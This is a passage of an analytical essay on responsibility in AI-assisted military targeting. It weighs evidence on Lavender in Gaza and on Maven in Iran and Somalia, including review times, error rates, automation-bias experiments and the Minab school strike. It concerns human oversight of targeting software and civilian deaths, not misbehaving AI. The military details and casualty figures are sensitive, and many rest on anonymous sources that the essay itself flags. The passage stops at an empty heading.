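All of these claims depend on finding out who made each choice. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) examined what American rules require officials to record when they buy software. They applied the planning phase of the Pentagon's main software-buying process to two hypothetical programs. One program recommended targets from imagery, radar and intercepted signals, and the other planned fuel-efficient flights. They judged whether the guidance gave officials explicit, partial or no instructions on five subjects, including testing and human oversight.

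The guidance covers testing explicitly when read with the Pentagon's supplementary advice on AI, but it covers human oversight only partially. The core guidance has no document dedicated to human oversight of AI, and it requires neither an oversight plan nor an official review of one before development begins. It also does not clearly require a record linking each software release to its data and model. An investigator might therefore be unable to find out who decided that one officer could review 200 names, or whether a wrong name came from old data or a faulty model.

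One person made all the judgments, and both programs were imaginary, so the study can't show that any real program lacks an oversight plan. A conscientious office could write one even though the core guidance doesn't require it. But the lack of a requirement makes it harder to blame officials later if their office didn't write one.

### Whether sharing responsibility weakens it

Sharing blame does not divide it, as sharing a bill for compensation does. The worry that each of the engineer, the buyer, the commander and the approver may feel that the others are more responsible, and that a court may find that nobody contributed enough to convict, confuses the two. Two companies that owe a family $1 million can pay half each. But if a foreman locks one fire exit and a manager locks the other, and workers die in a fire, neither man is only half to blame, because each did something he knew could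 trap people.

The same holds for a target list. An officer who could safely have refused to sign is still at fault for signing, even if a commander set an impossible pace. An engineer who adds doubtful names to the training data passes much of the responsibility to the commander if they clearly warn of the problem, but keeps it if they hide the problem. To assign responsibility for a particular setting, it is useful to ask who could have changed it and what they knew when they left it alone.

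In *Military AI Challenges Human Accountability*, Khachatryan proposes that each system's logs include a "responsibility matrix" linking every stage, from data collection to use, to identifiable people or teams. Legal, technical and operational authorities would also sign regular reviews. For Lavender, such a record could have shown who lowered the threshold on a given day and who approved the 15 or 20 deaths.

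A badly designed matrix could turn the approver into a moral crumple zone by listing her as responsible for every mistake. To prevent this, someone outside the chain of command should keep the record, and it should name the people who set the numbers as well as the approver. The military might still classify the record, but an internal investigator or a court with access to secret evidence could use it.

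Evidence can test much of what divides the four views. They disagree about how much software speeds up target production and whether hurried reviewers still catch the errors that matter. They also disagree about whether haste can be a crime, either for the approver or for the commander who demanded it. The last dispute is whether a professional signature certifies that the signer personally checked the target or only that everyone before her followed the procedure.

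## Whether partial automation speeds production and shortens review

Militaries and journalists have published many figures about the speed of AI-assisted targeting, but some are totals of nominations, some of approved targets and others of strikes. An air force with more bombs can strike more targets without finding them any faster, and software can nominate thousands of people whom nobody attacks. Hardly anyone has published figures on review time.

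### Israeli figures for targets, names and strikes

In 2019 the Israeli military set up a targets directorate, in which hundreds of officers and soldiers use AI to turn intelligence into targets. The best-known measure of its output comes from Aviv Kochavi, the military's chief of staff until January 2023. He said in Ynetnews' *IDF possesses Matrix-like capabilities, ex-Israeli army chief says* that the military used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the directorate produced 100 new ones every day during the war of May 2021. That would be a 730-fold increase in the daily rate.

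Kochavi spoke on the record and specified that he meant new targets, half of which the military attacked. But he was praising a unit created under his own command, and his comparison of quiet years with a war is misleading. *‘A mass assassination factory’*, in +972 Magazine, reports that Israel struck at least 5,266 targets in Gaza in 51 days in 2014, five years before the directorate existed. At 50 a year, analysts would have needed more than a century to find that many, so they must already have worked much faster in wartime, unless Kochavi's 50 left out many kinds of target.

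At an intelligence conference, he gave a far lower estimate. According to JNS, he said the military now produced a year's worth of targets in "a month or two, depending on the arena", which is six to 12 times as fast. He gave no underlying count there either, but this comparison contrasts peacetime with war less starkly and is probably the better guide.

The number of strikes rose by less. Based on +972 Magazine's totals, Israel struck about 155 targets a day in the war of 2008–09, 188 in 2012, between 103 and 122 in 2014, and 136 in 2021. The directorate was already working in 2021, but that year's daily rate was lower than in 2008–09 or 2012. In the first 35 days of the war that began in October 2023, the rate rose to about 429 a day.

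Another widely repeated number is 12,000 targets in the first 27 days of that war. The headline of Ynetnews' *Seek and destroy* says the military identified this many targets, but the article itself says it struck them. "Struck" is probably correct, because 12,000 in 27 days is close to the rate implied by the military's later total of 15,000 strikes in 35 days. The article also reports an average of 150 new targets a day and a tripling of the list of known targets. These numbers are hard to reconcile, because a list that tripled to 12,000 must have gained 8,000 targets, or nearly 300 a day.

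The 37,000 names attributed to Lavender are those of people the software flagged, many of whom may never have come before an approver. Fortune (2024) reported that the list reached that length "at one point", but noted that it could not verify the anonymous officers' accounts. Lowering the threshold for flagging someone makes the list longer, so its length is a poor measure of productivity.

It is also uncertain how much of the work the software does. RUSI's *Israel’s Targeting AI* says it is much more likely that machines search the intelligence for patterns and people then create the actual targets. This would still be faster than searching by hand, but the human work would reduce the time saved.

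### American figures from exercises and from Iran

The early American figures come from exercises. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) described how the army's XVIII Airborne Corps helped develop the Maven Smart System. Her team at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors, and watched one exercise. She reported that about 20 people using Maven had matched the performance of a targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

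The comparison is impressive but hard to check. Probasco did not attribute her interviews or say how many targets there were or how performance was measured. The soldiers were firing at practice targets, so a hurried mistake would not have killed civilians. The software has changed a great deal since then.

Probasco also reported that Army leaders hoped firing units could make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. A cell of 20 people doing nothing else would have 72 seconds of combined working time for each decision. If an analyst, an operations officer and a lawyer each had to look at every target, they would have 24 seconds apiece. Some dismissals would take only a glance, but at that rate there would be little time to open a folder.

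The most dramatic American figure measures how fast target data reached a missile launcher. In Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*, Brigadier General John Cogbill said that a "digital target pass" took 743 minutes in 2020 and now took less than one. In the 2020 test, an algorithm found an inflatable tank in a satellite image, and the system sent the data to a Marine launcher. Cogbill did not say how long anyone spent deciding whether to fire.

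In the war in Iran, American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes this as ten times what was possible before Maven, but does not name the earlier campaign it used for comparison. It also asserts that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, but offers no test of this claim.

The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* provides more useful evidence. It reports interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation of the Minab school strike, who said that staff in past conflicts spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets and that Maven condensed much of this work into several minutes. The officials were unnamed, but they had seen evidence from an actual operation. The work they described included checking that targets fitted the operation's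 objectives, but not final approval, and they gave no figure for how long lawyers or commanders then spent on each target.

The pace fell after the first day. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) reports nearly 2,000 targets in the first four days, which leaves an average of about 330 a day for the last three. Commanders had the same software on all four days, so the first day's pace probably depended heavily on the lists they had already prepared.

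An opinion article, *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), cites Reuters for the claim that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran. "Supported" could mean that the software found the target or only displayed it on a map.

| Figure | What it measures | Who gave it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 a year to 100 a day, Gaza | New targets | Kochavi, on the record | Compares quiet years with a war |
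| A year's targets in one or two months | New targets | Kochavi, on the record | No published count |
| 12,000 in 27 days, Gaza | Probably strikes | Ynetnews, reporting on Israeli Military Intelligence | Headline and article disagree |
| 37,000 names, Gaza | People flagged by software | Anonymous officers | Depends on the threshold |
| About 20 seconds a name, Gaza | Review time | One anonymous officer | May not be typical |
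| 20 staff for the work of 2,000 | Staff needed in exercises | Probasco, from unattributed interviews | No total of targets |
| 743 minutes to under one | Time to pass target data | Cogbill, on the record | Not a review time |
| Over 1,000 in 24 hours, Iran | Targets struck | CSIS and the Los Angeles Times | Many causes besides software |
| Hours to several minutes, Iran | Time to prepare lists | Unnamed officials in the Pentagon's investigation | Leaves out final approval |

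The evidence that software speeds up target production is fairly strong, since Israeli commanders, American officers and investigators of a disaster all report it. They disagree widely about how much faster it is. The table contains only one review time, reported by one man.

### Why faster finding puts pressure on review

Suppose a nomination takes *g* hours to find and *r* hours to review. Software then makes finding *s* times faster and leaves the review unchanged. The total time falls from *g* + *r* to *g*/*s* + *r*, so the whole process speeds up by:

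(*g* + *r*) / (*g*/*s* + *r*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer can speed up a program only so far, because some steps have to wait for others.

No military has published the real values, so these are illustrative. If finding takes four hours and review takes half an hour, software that makes finding 40 times faster cuts the total from four and a half hours to 36 minutes, making the whole process 7.5 times faster. Review's share of the time rises from 11 per cent to 83 per cent. Even if finding took no time, the process would be at most nine times faster while each review lasted half an hour.

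A commander who wants still more targets can buy better software or allow less time for review.

| Finding | Review | Total time per nomination | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 times faster | 30 minutes | 36 minutes | 7.5 |
| 80 times faster | 30 minutes | 33 minutes | 8.2 |
| 40 times faster | 15 minutes | 21 minutes | 12.9 |
| 40 times faster | 20 seconds | 6 minutes 20 seconds | 42.6 |

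Doubling the software's speed again would barely speed up the whole process, but halving the review time would make it about 70 per cent faster. The commander of Israel's Unit 8200, who called people a bottleneck in both finding and approving targets, seems to have felt this pressure to shorten review. Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a newsletter critical of claims about AI, quotes his complaint that however many people an army assigns, "you still cannot produce enough targets per day".

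The formula does not require a commander to shorten reviews. Suppose a headquarters has 45 analysts on eight-hour shifts, with the same illustrative times. Before the software arrives, 40 of them find targets and five review them, and together they process 80 nominations a day. If everyone keeps the same job once it arrives, the 40 finders produce 3,200 nominations a day and the five reviewers have 45 seconds for each. But if the commander moves most of the finders into review, the same 45 people can handle 600 nominations a day and give each one the full half-hour.

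Staff can be reassigned only to a limited extent, because an analyst skilled at searching satellite images can't replace a military lawyer, and only a few officers may approve an attack. The pressure will therefore be worst at the last stages, where reviewers are hardest to replace.

CSIS quotes Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, as saying that before such software, people spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and "like 3 percent" analysing it. If the analysis still took as long as before, eliminating the gathering entirely would make the work about 33 times faster. CSIS also cites an anonymous official who claims that computer vision makes targeting ten times faster and that large language models add a fivefold increase. If the two gains multiply, targeting becomes 50 times faster, which Cukor's ratio allows only if people also spend less time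 on analysis. Both may have been speaking loosely, and neither was describing legal review or approval. Still, anyone who claims a very large overall speed-up should be able to explain what happened to the work people still do.

### How long it would take to review 37,000 names

At 20 seconds each, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. At 30 minutes each, the reviews would take 18,500 hours, or more than 2,300 shifts.

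By the longer figure, one officer could not feasibly have reviewed every name, but the targets directorate had hundreds of staff. A hundred trained reviewers could have given every name half an hour in 23 working days, and 200 could have done it in 12. These numbers cast doubt on the claim of an Israeli intelligence source who, as The Conversation recounts, told Middle East Eye that having a human review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all".

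The military also needed to review only the names it was about to attack. If it struck 12,000 targets in 27 days, reviewing each for half an hour would have taken 6,000 hours, or 28 people working eight hours every day. Three separate half-hour reviews of each target would have taken about 83 people. More would have been needed in practice, because strikes come in bursts, some files need much longer than half an hour, and somebody has to check again just before an attack. The number would still have been modest for an army at war.

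Scale is the main problem with such systems, according to Verfassungsblog, because software can flag thousands of people almost at once and overwhelm reviewers. The staffing sums suggest that scale alone did not make 20-second reviews necessary in Gaza. The officer who gave that figure said he did "dozens of them every day", as quoted by Intimacies of Remote Warfare, a research project at Utrecht University. Even 90 names at 20 seconds each would have taken him only half an hour. He may well have had other work, but he also said that he had "zero added-value as a human", so he seems to have kept his reviews short partly because he thought they were pointless.

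The same officer, B., gave another reason to doubt that the software was the only cause. In the passage quoted by Common Dreams, he described taking just a few seconds to verify a target, but said that "at first, we did checks". If reviews grew shorter after officers already had Lavender, something besides its arrival must explain the change. Officers may have come to trust it, or their superiors may have asked for more targets or stopped requiring the checks.

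### What else raised the tempo

The mix of targets also changed in Gaza in October 2023. Nearly half of the targets in the first five days, 1,329 out of 2,687, were what the Israeli military calls "power targets", mostly high-rises and public buildings. Israel had struck only nine power targets in the entire 2021 war. Sources told +972 Magazine that the military had bombed such buildings in earlier wars to pressure Hamas through the civilian population, while the air force's chief of staff said that every attack had a legitimate military target.

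Without the power targets, the rate for those five days falls from 537 a day to about 272, which is twice the overall rate of 2021 instead of four times. The comparison is rough, because the opening days of a war tend to be the busiest and software may have helped find some of the power targets. But it shows how much a decision about what to bomb can add to a total that readers might otherwise credit to AI.

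The length of the bombing in Gaza is the clearest sign of the machine's contribution. Sources told +972 Magazine that the air force ran out of targets of military value after three weeks in 2014 and after ten days in 2021. In 2023 it kept bombing, and two people familiar with the operation said the Gospel had refilled the list with hundreds of new targets, according to a Washington Post investigation carried by the NZ Herald. But the directorate was already producing 100 targets a day in 2021, when the air force still ran short. Improved software may explain some of the difference, and the decision to bomb the homes of junior fighters probably explains much of the rest, since it gave the software far more people to look for.

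Israel also had more weapons and faster ways of assigning them. Kochavi said that the military's stock of explosives and missiles had grown significantly, and that every brigade now had access to cells that could arrange attacks. In the first five days of the 2023 war, the air force dropped 6,000 bombs. Early in the war, engineers built an app called Benji. Once the military had found a target, the app sped up the process by immediately matching the target to a bomb, missile or shell.

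In Iran, preparation mattered at least as much. An Israeli military source quoted in Ynetnews' *This is how the IDF's 'target bank' was built for Iran* said hundreds of intelligence staff had spent many months building target lists. Those lists had grown by hundreds of per cent since the war with Iran in June 2025. By the second week of the 2026 war, Israel had struck only dozens of targets that were not already on the lists, and it could find those because it controlled the air over Tehran. The source had an obvious reason to praise his colleagues, but in this account he credits staff, surveillance and time, and never mentions AI.

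Some of the time saved in planning the American strikes could have been saved without AI. The officials who spoke to the Los Angeles Times said that the Trump administration's demand for an overwhelming assault shortened the time for settling the targets. The Pentagon had also removed people who might have slowed the process. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of several civilian-harm teams by about 90 per cent, and the team at Central Command, which ran the campaign, went from ten people to one. Those teams' reviews had been routine but not mandatory, and planners did not involve the remaining staff.

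The order and the software are connected causes, though, because a president is more likely to demand a thousand targets in a day if planners say they can deliver them. Software can also search more material than people ever could. In 2022 an executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to view a single day of its imagery. Without automation, most of those images would never produce a target, however urgent the order. But nobody has published data showing how many of the strikes in Gaza or Iran depended on automation.

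### The missing review times

The most important gap is that neither the Israeli nor the American military has released logged review times. They may well have them for at least some stages, because Maven carries a nomination digitally from the analyst to the people who choose targets. It would be technically simple to record when someone opened a file and when they approved it.

Outsiders would need the spread of times at each stage, not only the average. If an officer spends 20 seconds on each of nine targets and 57 minutes on the tenth, the average is six minutes, which is far from the length of any of the ten reviews. Outsiders would also need the number of nominations per reviewer and the share that reviewers rejected, and it would help to know whether reviewers opened the evidence behind the summary. Even good logs could be misleading, because a file may be open while nobody is reading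 it, and an officer who approves a target in ten seconds may have discussed it for an hour beforehand.

To isolate the effect of the software, researchers would have to compare reviews of similar targets before and after a unit adopted it, with the same staff and the same daily demand for targets. A military could also test this in an exercise by giving one group of reviewers an AI-ranked list and another a list made by analysts, then changing the number of targets each group had to clear. If reviews became shorter only when this quota rose, the quota would be the main cause. If reviews were shorter with the AI list at the same quota, reviewers would be giving the software's nominations less scrutiny.

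Klaudia Klonowska's *AI-Based Targeting in Gaza* (Lieber Institute, 2024) called for research on the actual effects of these systems. More than two years later, the only public review time from a real campaign is still one officer's estimate of 20 seconds. The Pentagon's report on Minab could provide another, if investigators recorded when each person opened and approved the file. Officials say the investigation has been almost complete for months, but the Pentagon has not released the report.

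## Whether hurried reviewers catch the machine's errors

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is one reason to doubt that reviewers can spot a wrong target in seconds. People also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, and reject a machine's advice even when it is good. Accepting a wrong nomination may kill a civilian, while rejecting a correct one usually lets a fighter escape. Rejecting good advice can also kill civilians if the software was warning against a strike.

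### Cadets who could check the answer

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin report what they call the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. In May 2025 they surveyed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. All were still students, so the sample included no one who approves targets on duty.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, had earlier given the same test to about 9,000 adults in nine countries. For its comparison group, the West Point study used the 702 who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

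Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings, wing tips and tail. They then classified ten aircraft, with either ten or seven seconds for each. After most answers, they received advice that the survey attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and they could change their answer. The advice was randomly correct or incorrect.

Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias in the easier rounds, in which people could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer themselves. Across all of these rounds, including those in which the AI was right, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 per cent of the time and the public 9.0 per cent. After adjusting for age, sex, skill and attitudes to AI, the researchers estimated that 8.3 per cent of cadets and 18.2 per cent of the public followed the AI when it was wrong.

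Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI explains the difference, though they say they can't prove it. The cadets did know more about AI, with 33 of the 236 answering both quiz questions correctly, compared with 25 of the roughly 9,000 adults in the earlier survey. But in the statistical model, neither people's background in AI nor their accuracy in practice rounds predicted whether they followed wrong advice, so the study doesn't identify what protected the cadets.

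The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when it described the adviser as still undergoing tests. The description made almost no difference to the public. Giving more weight to a tested adviser is sensible, but in this experiment the "tested" adviser was no more likely to be right. Approvers who did the same would depend on someone telling them honestly how the software had been tested.

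### People who could not check

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found far more deference in a simulated drone war. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had carried. After a robot agreed or disagreed at random, they could change their answer, and then they decided whether to fire a missile. The instructions included a reminder that mistakes could kill children.

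When the robot disagreed, 135 participants in a laboratory reversed 58.3 per cent of their identifications, and another 423 online reversed 67.3 per cent. Disagreement cut accuracy from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent in the laboratory and from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent online, where the final figure was worse than chance. The online participants' first answers were right about two times in three, so the robot, which disagreed at random, was wrong in about two-thirds of its disagreements, and participants usually followed it.

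A human-like robot had only slightly more influence than a plain one. One online version showed the verdict in a text box, which is closer to what an approver would see on a targeting screen. People still deferred to it 65.1 per cent of the time.

Some of this deference was reasonable, because participants were only about 55 per cent confident in their first answers and nobody told them that the advice was random. Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task did not model real targeting and that future studies should include people with relevant expertise.

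The two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable, because Holbrook and colleagues counted only cases in which the robot disagreed. But the gap between 8 per cent and two-thirds is too large for that to explain much of it. A more likely explanation is that the cadets could work out the right answer from the aircraft's shape, while the drone participants had no way to recover a symbol they had half forgotten. An approver who can open the folder is more like the cadets, while one who sees only a score and a summary is more like the drone participants, however well trained she is.

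### What hurry adds

None of these experiments isolates the effect of hurry. In the aircraft test, people switched answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds had both shorter time limits and more obscured pictures. In the drone experiments, participants saw the pictures only briefly but could then think for as long as they liked. They still deferred to the robot, which suggests that extra time helps reviewers little when they have nothing more to look at.

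*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI advice in pathology, varied time pressure. The AI improved participants' performance overall. Time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, contrary to the researchers' expectation, but it made the consequences worse. When participants followed wrong advice in a hurry, their performance fell by more than the lack of time alone would explain. The researchers caution that the way they simulated time pressure may have affected the result.

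If the same holds in targeting, counting how often hurried approvers change a correct decision would understate the damage. An approver who accepts a wrong classification might still notice the family next door if she has half an hour, but miss them if she has 20 seconds. Medical staff reading slides are a poor substitute for officers choosing targets, though, and no published experiment appears to have varied the review time of serving military approvers.

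### Rejecting good advice

Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of the easy rounds and the public in 45.1 per cent. Taken at face value, these rates would make algorithm aversion a far bigger problem than automation bias.

The figure is probably much too high. Kahn and colleagues write that they kept only rounds in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer, but their count appears to include rounds in which it agreed. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, there should have been about 524 easy rounds with AI advice, and the AI should have contradicted the cadet in only about half of them. They counted 516. A cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and kept her answer would then have been recorded as rejecting good advice. The figures for automation bias are more reliable, because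 a person can only switch to a wrong answer if the advice contradicted a right one.

Algorithm aversion is still a danger. Kahn and colleagues cite the *Vincennes* disaster of 1988, in which they say the ship's Aegis system correctly identified the Iranian airliner and the crew rejected its output under extreme stress. The US Navy's inquiry supports the narrower claim that the system's data showed the airliner climbing while members of the crew reported that it was descending.

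People may also distrust a machine on some subjects and trust it on others. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advisers in military ethical decisions, participants often doubted that a robot could understand morality. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." This distrust may not do much to help reviewers catch errors in target lists, because the software presents its output as fact. An officer who would never let a program decide how many deaths are acceptable may still readily accept its classification of a man as a fighter.

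Training could change the balance between the two errors, though the relationship isn't linear. Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to be wary of it, those who knew a little to trust it too much, and those who knew a lot to judge it better. Their results followed this pattern. The probability of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, rose to 25 per cent for those with some, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. But these figures include switches to a correct answer, so the lowest could reflect better judgement or more stubbornness. A short course might even be harmful if it teaches officers just enough to trust AI too much.

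Experience with a particular system may instead make reviewers less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a machine that was consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. An officer who starts out sceptical but sees 50 good nominations in a row has some reason to relax, and may then miss the next bad one.

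Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the AI's recommendation, or showing it only on request. Participants in the aircraft and drone experiments already gave their own answer first. Someone reviewing a ranked list sees the software's answer first, so the experiments may understate the problem. A headquarters could hide the score until an analyst has recorded an opinion, but a 20-second review doesn't leave time for that.

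### What Lavender's 10 per cent measured

The only public error rate for an Israeli target list is Lavender's, at about 10 per cent. In the hand check that officers described to +972 Magazine, this was the share of sampled names whose link to an armed group the checkers could not confirm. Verfassungsblog notes that some of the people marked reportedly had only a loose connection to a militant group or none.

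Staff found these errors by examining the names, so a reviewer who made the same check could presumably have found most of them too. The 10 per cent figure therefore includes mistakes that people can catch. It excludes any that the staff made along with the software, for example because both relied on the same bad informant.

The figure also describes the list before anyone reviewed individual names. It is not the share of strikes that killed the wrong person, because reviewers may have removed some wrong names and the military did not attack everyone on the list. The figure does not count fighters whom Lavender missed.

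A strike can also go wrong when Lavender has identified the target correctly. According to Verfassungsblog, officers used another system, called "Where's Daddy?", to learn when a target had entered his home. Sometimes the bombing came so much later that he had already left, and it killed his family.

In a footnote citing the Washington Post, Kahn and colleagues write that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were probably incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders accepted. This conflicts with the officer's description of his own 20-second reviews, but they do not dispute the error rate.

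Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that the American system Maven correctly identifies objects, such as trucks, about 60 per cent of the time. The figure measures object recognition in images, so it doesn't show that Lavender was more accurate than Maven. Nor does it show that 40 per cent of American nominations were wrong, because an analyst would normally look at a detection before it became a nomination.

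### How the errors add up

The number of wrong targets that get through depends on the length of the list, the software's error rate and the share of errors that reviewers miss:

wrong targets approved = nominations × error rate × share of errors missed

The table uses Lavender's reported error rate in most rows. The numbers of nominations and the catch rates are illustrative, because no military has published how many errors its reviewers catch.

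| Nominations | Error rate | Wrong nominations | Share caught | Wrong targets approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 80% | 20 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 | 80% | 200 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 | 30% | 700 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 | 98% | 20 |
| 10,000 | 2% | 200 | 10% | 180 |

With 1,000 nominations and careful reviewers, 20 wrong targets get through. If the list grows tenfold and reviewers are so rushed that they catch only 30 per cent of the errors, 700 get through, 35 times as many. The longer list accounts for a factor of 10 and the hurried reviews for a factor of 3.5. If reviewers approve every correct nomination, wrong targets rise from about 2 per cent of the approved list to about 7 per cent.

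To keep the number of missed errors at 20 with the longer list, reviewers would have to catch 98 per cent of all errors, which would mean being much more careful with ten times the workload.

Better software could help more than better reviewers. If engineers cut the error rate to 2 per cent and reviewers grew so trusting that they caught only one error in ten, 180 wrong targets would get through, far fewer than 700. So automation bias doesn't by itself show that a military should avoid accurate software. But somebody has to keep measuring the accuracy, because reviewers who catch one error in ten would hardly notice if the error rate went back up.

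### Maven in Somalia

Evidence from real operations is scarce. The most direct attempt to find some is a joint investigation by Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian harm, and The Intercept, an American news site. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) draws on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, who dates Maven's arrival in Somalia to December 2017, when American forces there were fighting the armed group al-Shabaab. *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives the counts for the two years on either side of that date.

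| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to American forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The investigation found no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The headline of The Intercept's version, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), is correct about the order of events, but readers could easily assume from it that Maven caused the deaths.

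Most of the rise in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. Before Maven, each strike killed an average of 0.39 civilians. At that rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60, so the extra strikes account for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect a higher average toll per strike. The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians is also weaker evidence than it looks. About nine of the 64 strikes before Maven (one in seven) harmed civilians, and four more would have nearly erased the difference.

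A change of policy could explain much of the increase. President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities" earlier in 2017. Before that, American forces needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The military also relied more on private contractors. Because the rules changed before Maven arrived, the "before" period includes several months under the looser rules. Comparing only those months with the period after December 2017 would be fairer, but would leave very few strikes to study.

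The Pentagon rarely says which strikes used AI. Bot Mutiny reports that The Intercept itself calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. Either software meant to find more targets or looser rules would be expected to increase the number of strikes.

The civilian toll is disputed. In February 2020 The Intercept (2020) reported that the US command for Africa had acknowledged only two civilian deaths from more than a decade of operations in Somalia, while Airwars estimated between 71 and 139. The two were a woman and a child whom an American strike killed near El Buur in April 2018. Pulitzer Center (2023) carries reporting on the investigation of that strike, in which the Pentagon acknowledged their deaths.

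Airwars' own minimum has also risen, since its current figures for these four years add up to 104, more than its 2020 minimum for the whole campaign. New America warns in *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* that several forces operate in Somalia, so others may have carried out some of the strikes that Airwars attributes to the United States.

The software was also crude. Manson reports that the first Maven models correctly detected fewer than 30 per cent of objects in unfamiliar terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times fewer than 10 per cent. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because engineers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. Palantir, which now supplies the Maven Smart System, told the investigators that its technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war".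 Its statement included no data, and evidence from Somalia in 2017 can't show whether the claim is true of the current version.

### The vehicle in Barisha

A correct detection can still lead to a mistaken attack, as it did during an American raid in Syria in October 2019. Special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. Shabibi writes that Maven detected a vehicle that the military's human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it.

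A farm labourer named Barakat later told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had been in the vehicle, on their way home from work at an olive press. The strike killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim that it had harmed civilians and has never released the results of a second review.

If Barakat's account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, so an accuracy test would record no error. The mistake was deciding that the people inside were a threat. Without Maven, the observers might never have noticed them, and the commander would have had nothing to decide. Software that finds more objects gives people more chances to misjudge them, even if every detection is correct. The commander had more reason to hurry than someone working through a list of buildings, because a raid was under way nearby.

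A later case is also hard to interpret. Airwars reports that the US military publicly credited Maven with helping to identify targets for strikes in Iraq in February 2024. The Pentagon eventually admitted one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. His death does not show that Maven picked a wrong target, because a strike on a correct target can also kill bystanders.

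### How AI could spare civilians

The best case for AI starts with the many mistakes people make without it. In the laboratory drone experiment, participants got more than a quarter of their identifications wrong before the robot offered an opinion. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, from CNA, an American research organisation that works for the military, identifies many ways AI could address risk factors seen in real operations, often using existing techniques. Verfassungsblog likewise argues that well-made software could flag protected buildings faster and more accurately than human officers.

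The most promising uses of software would be to find reasons not to strike. For example, software could compare this morning's image of a warehouse with the one in the folder and warn the approver if a market has opened beside it. A false alarm would usually only delay the strike, and automation bias would help protect civilians, because a hurried approver who trusted the warning would hold fire. In both drone experiments, people were more willing to change "enemy" to "civilian" than the reverse.

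Approvers may come to treat the absence of a warning as clearance. Psychologists call it an error of omission when someone fails to act because a machine raised no alarm. Kahn and colleagues' experiment couldn't measure such errors, because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers. A military that adopted such software would have to test how often the software misses a market and whether approvers still look for markets themselves.

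According to Inside Story's review of Manson's book, Maven's builders mainly wanted to prevent deaths among soldiers, and there is little sign that they paid much attention to civilian casualties. The record in Somalia is therefore a poor guide to what software designed to protect civilians could do.

Someone would also have to pay for that software and insist on its use. Congress required the Pentagon to set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to develop training and doctrine for reducing civilian deaths. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* reports that the second Trump administration has sought to close the center, which would require Congress to change the law.

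## Whether a hurried approval can be a crime: the Minab school strike

On the morning of Saturday 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. Saturday is a school day in Iran, and lessons were under way. The missiles killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Whether an approver who mistakes a school for a naval base has committed a crime depends on her state of mind at the time. Lawyers disagree about which state of mind is enough, and most of the evidence about what people knew before the Minab strike comes from anonymous officials.

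### What outsiders can verify

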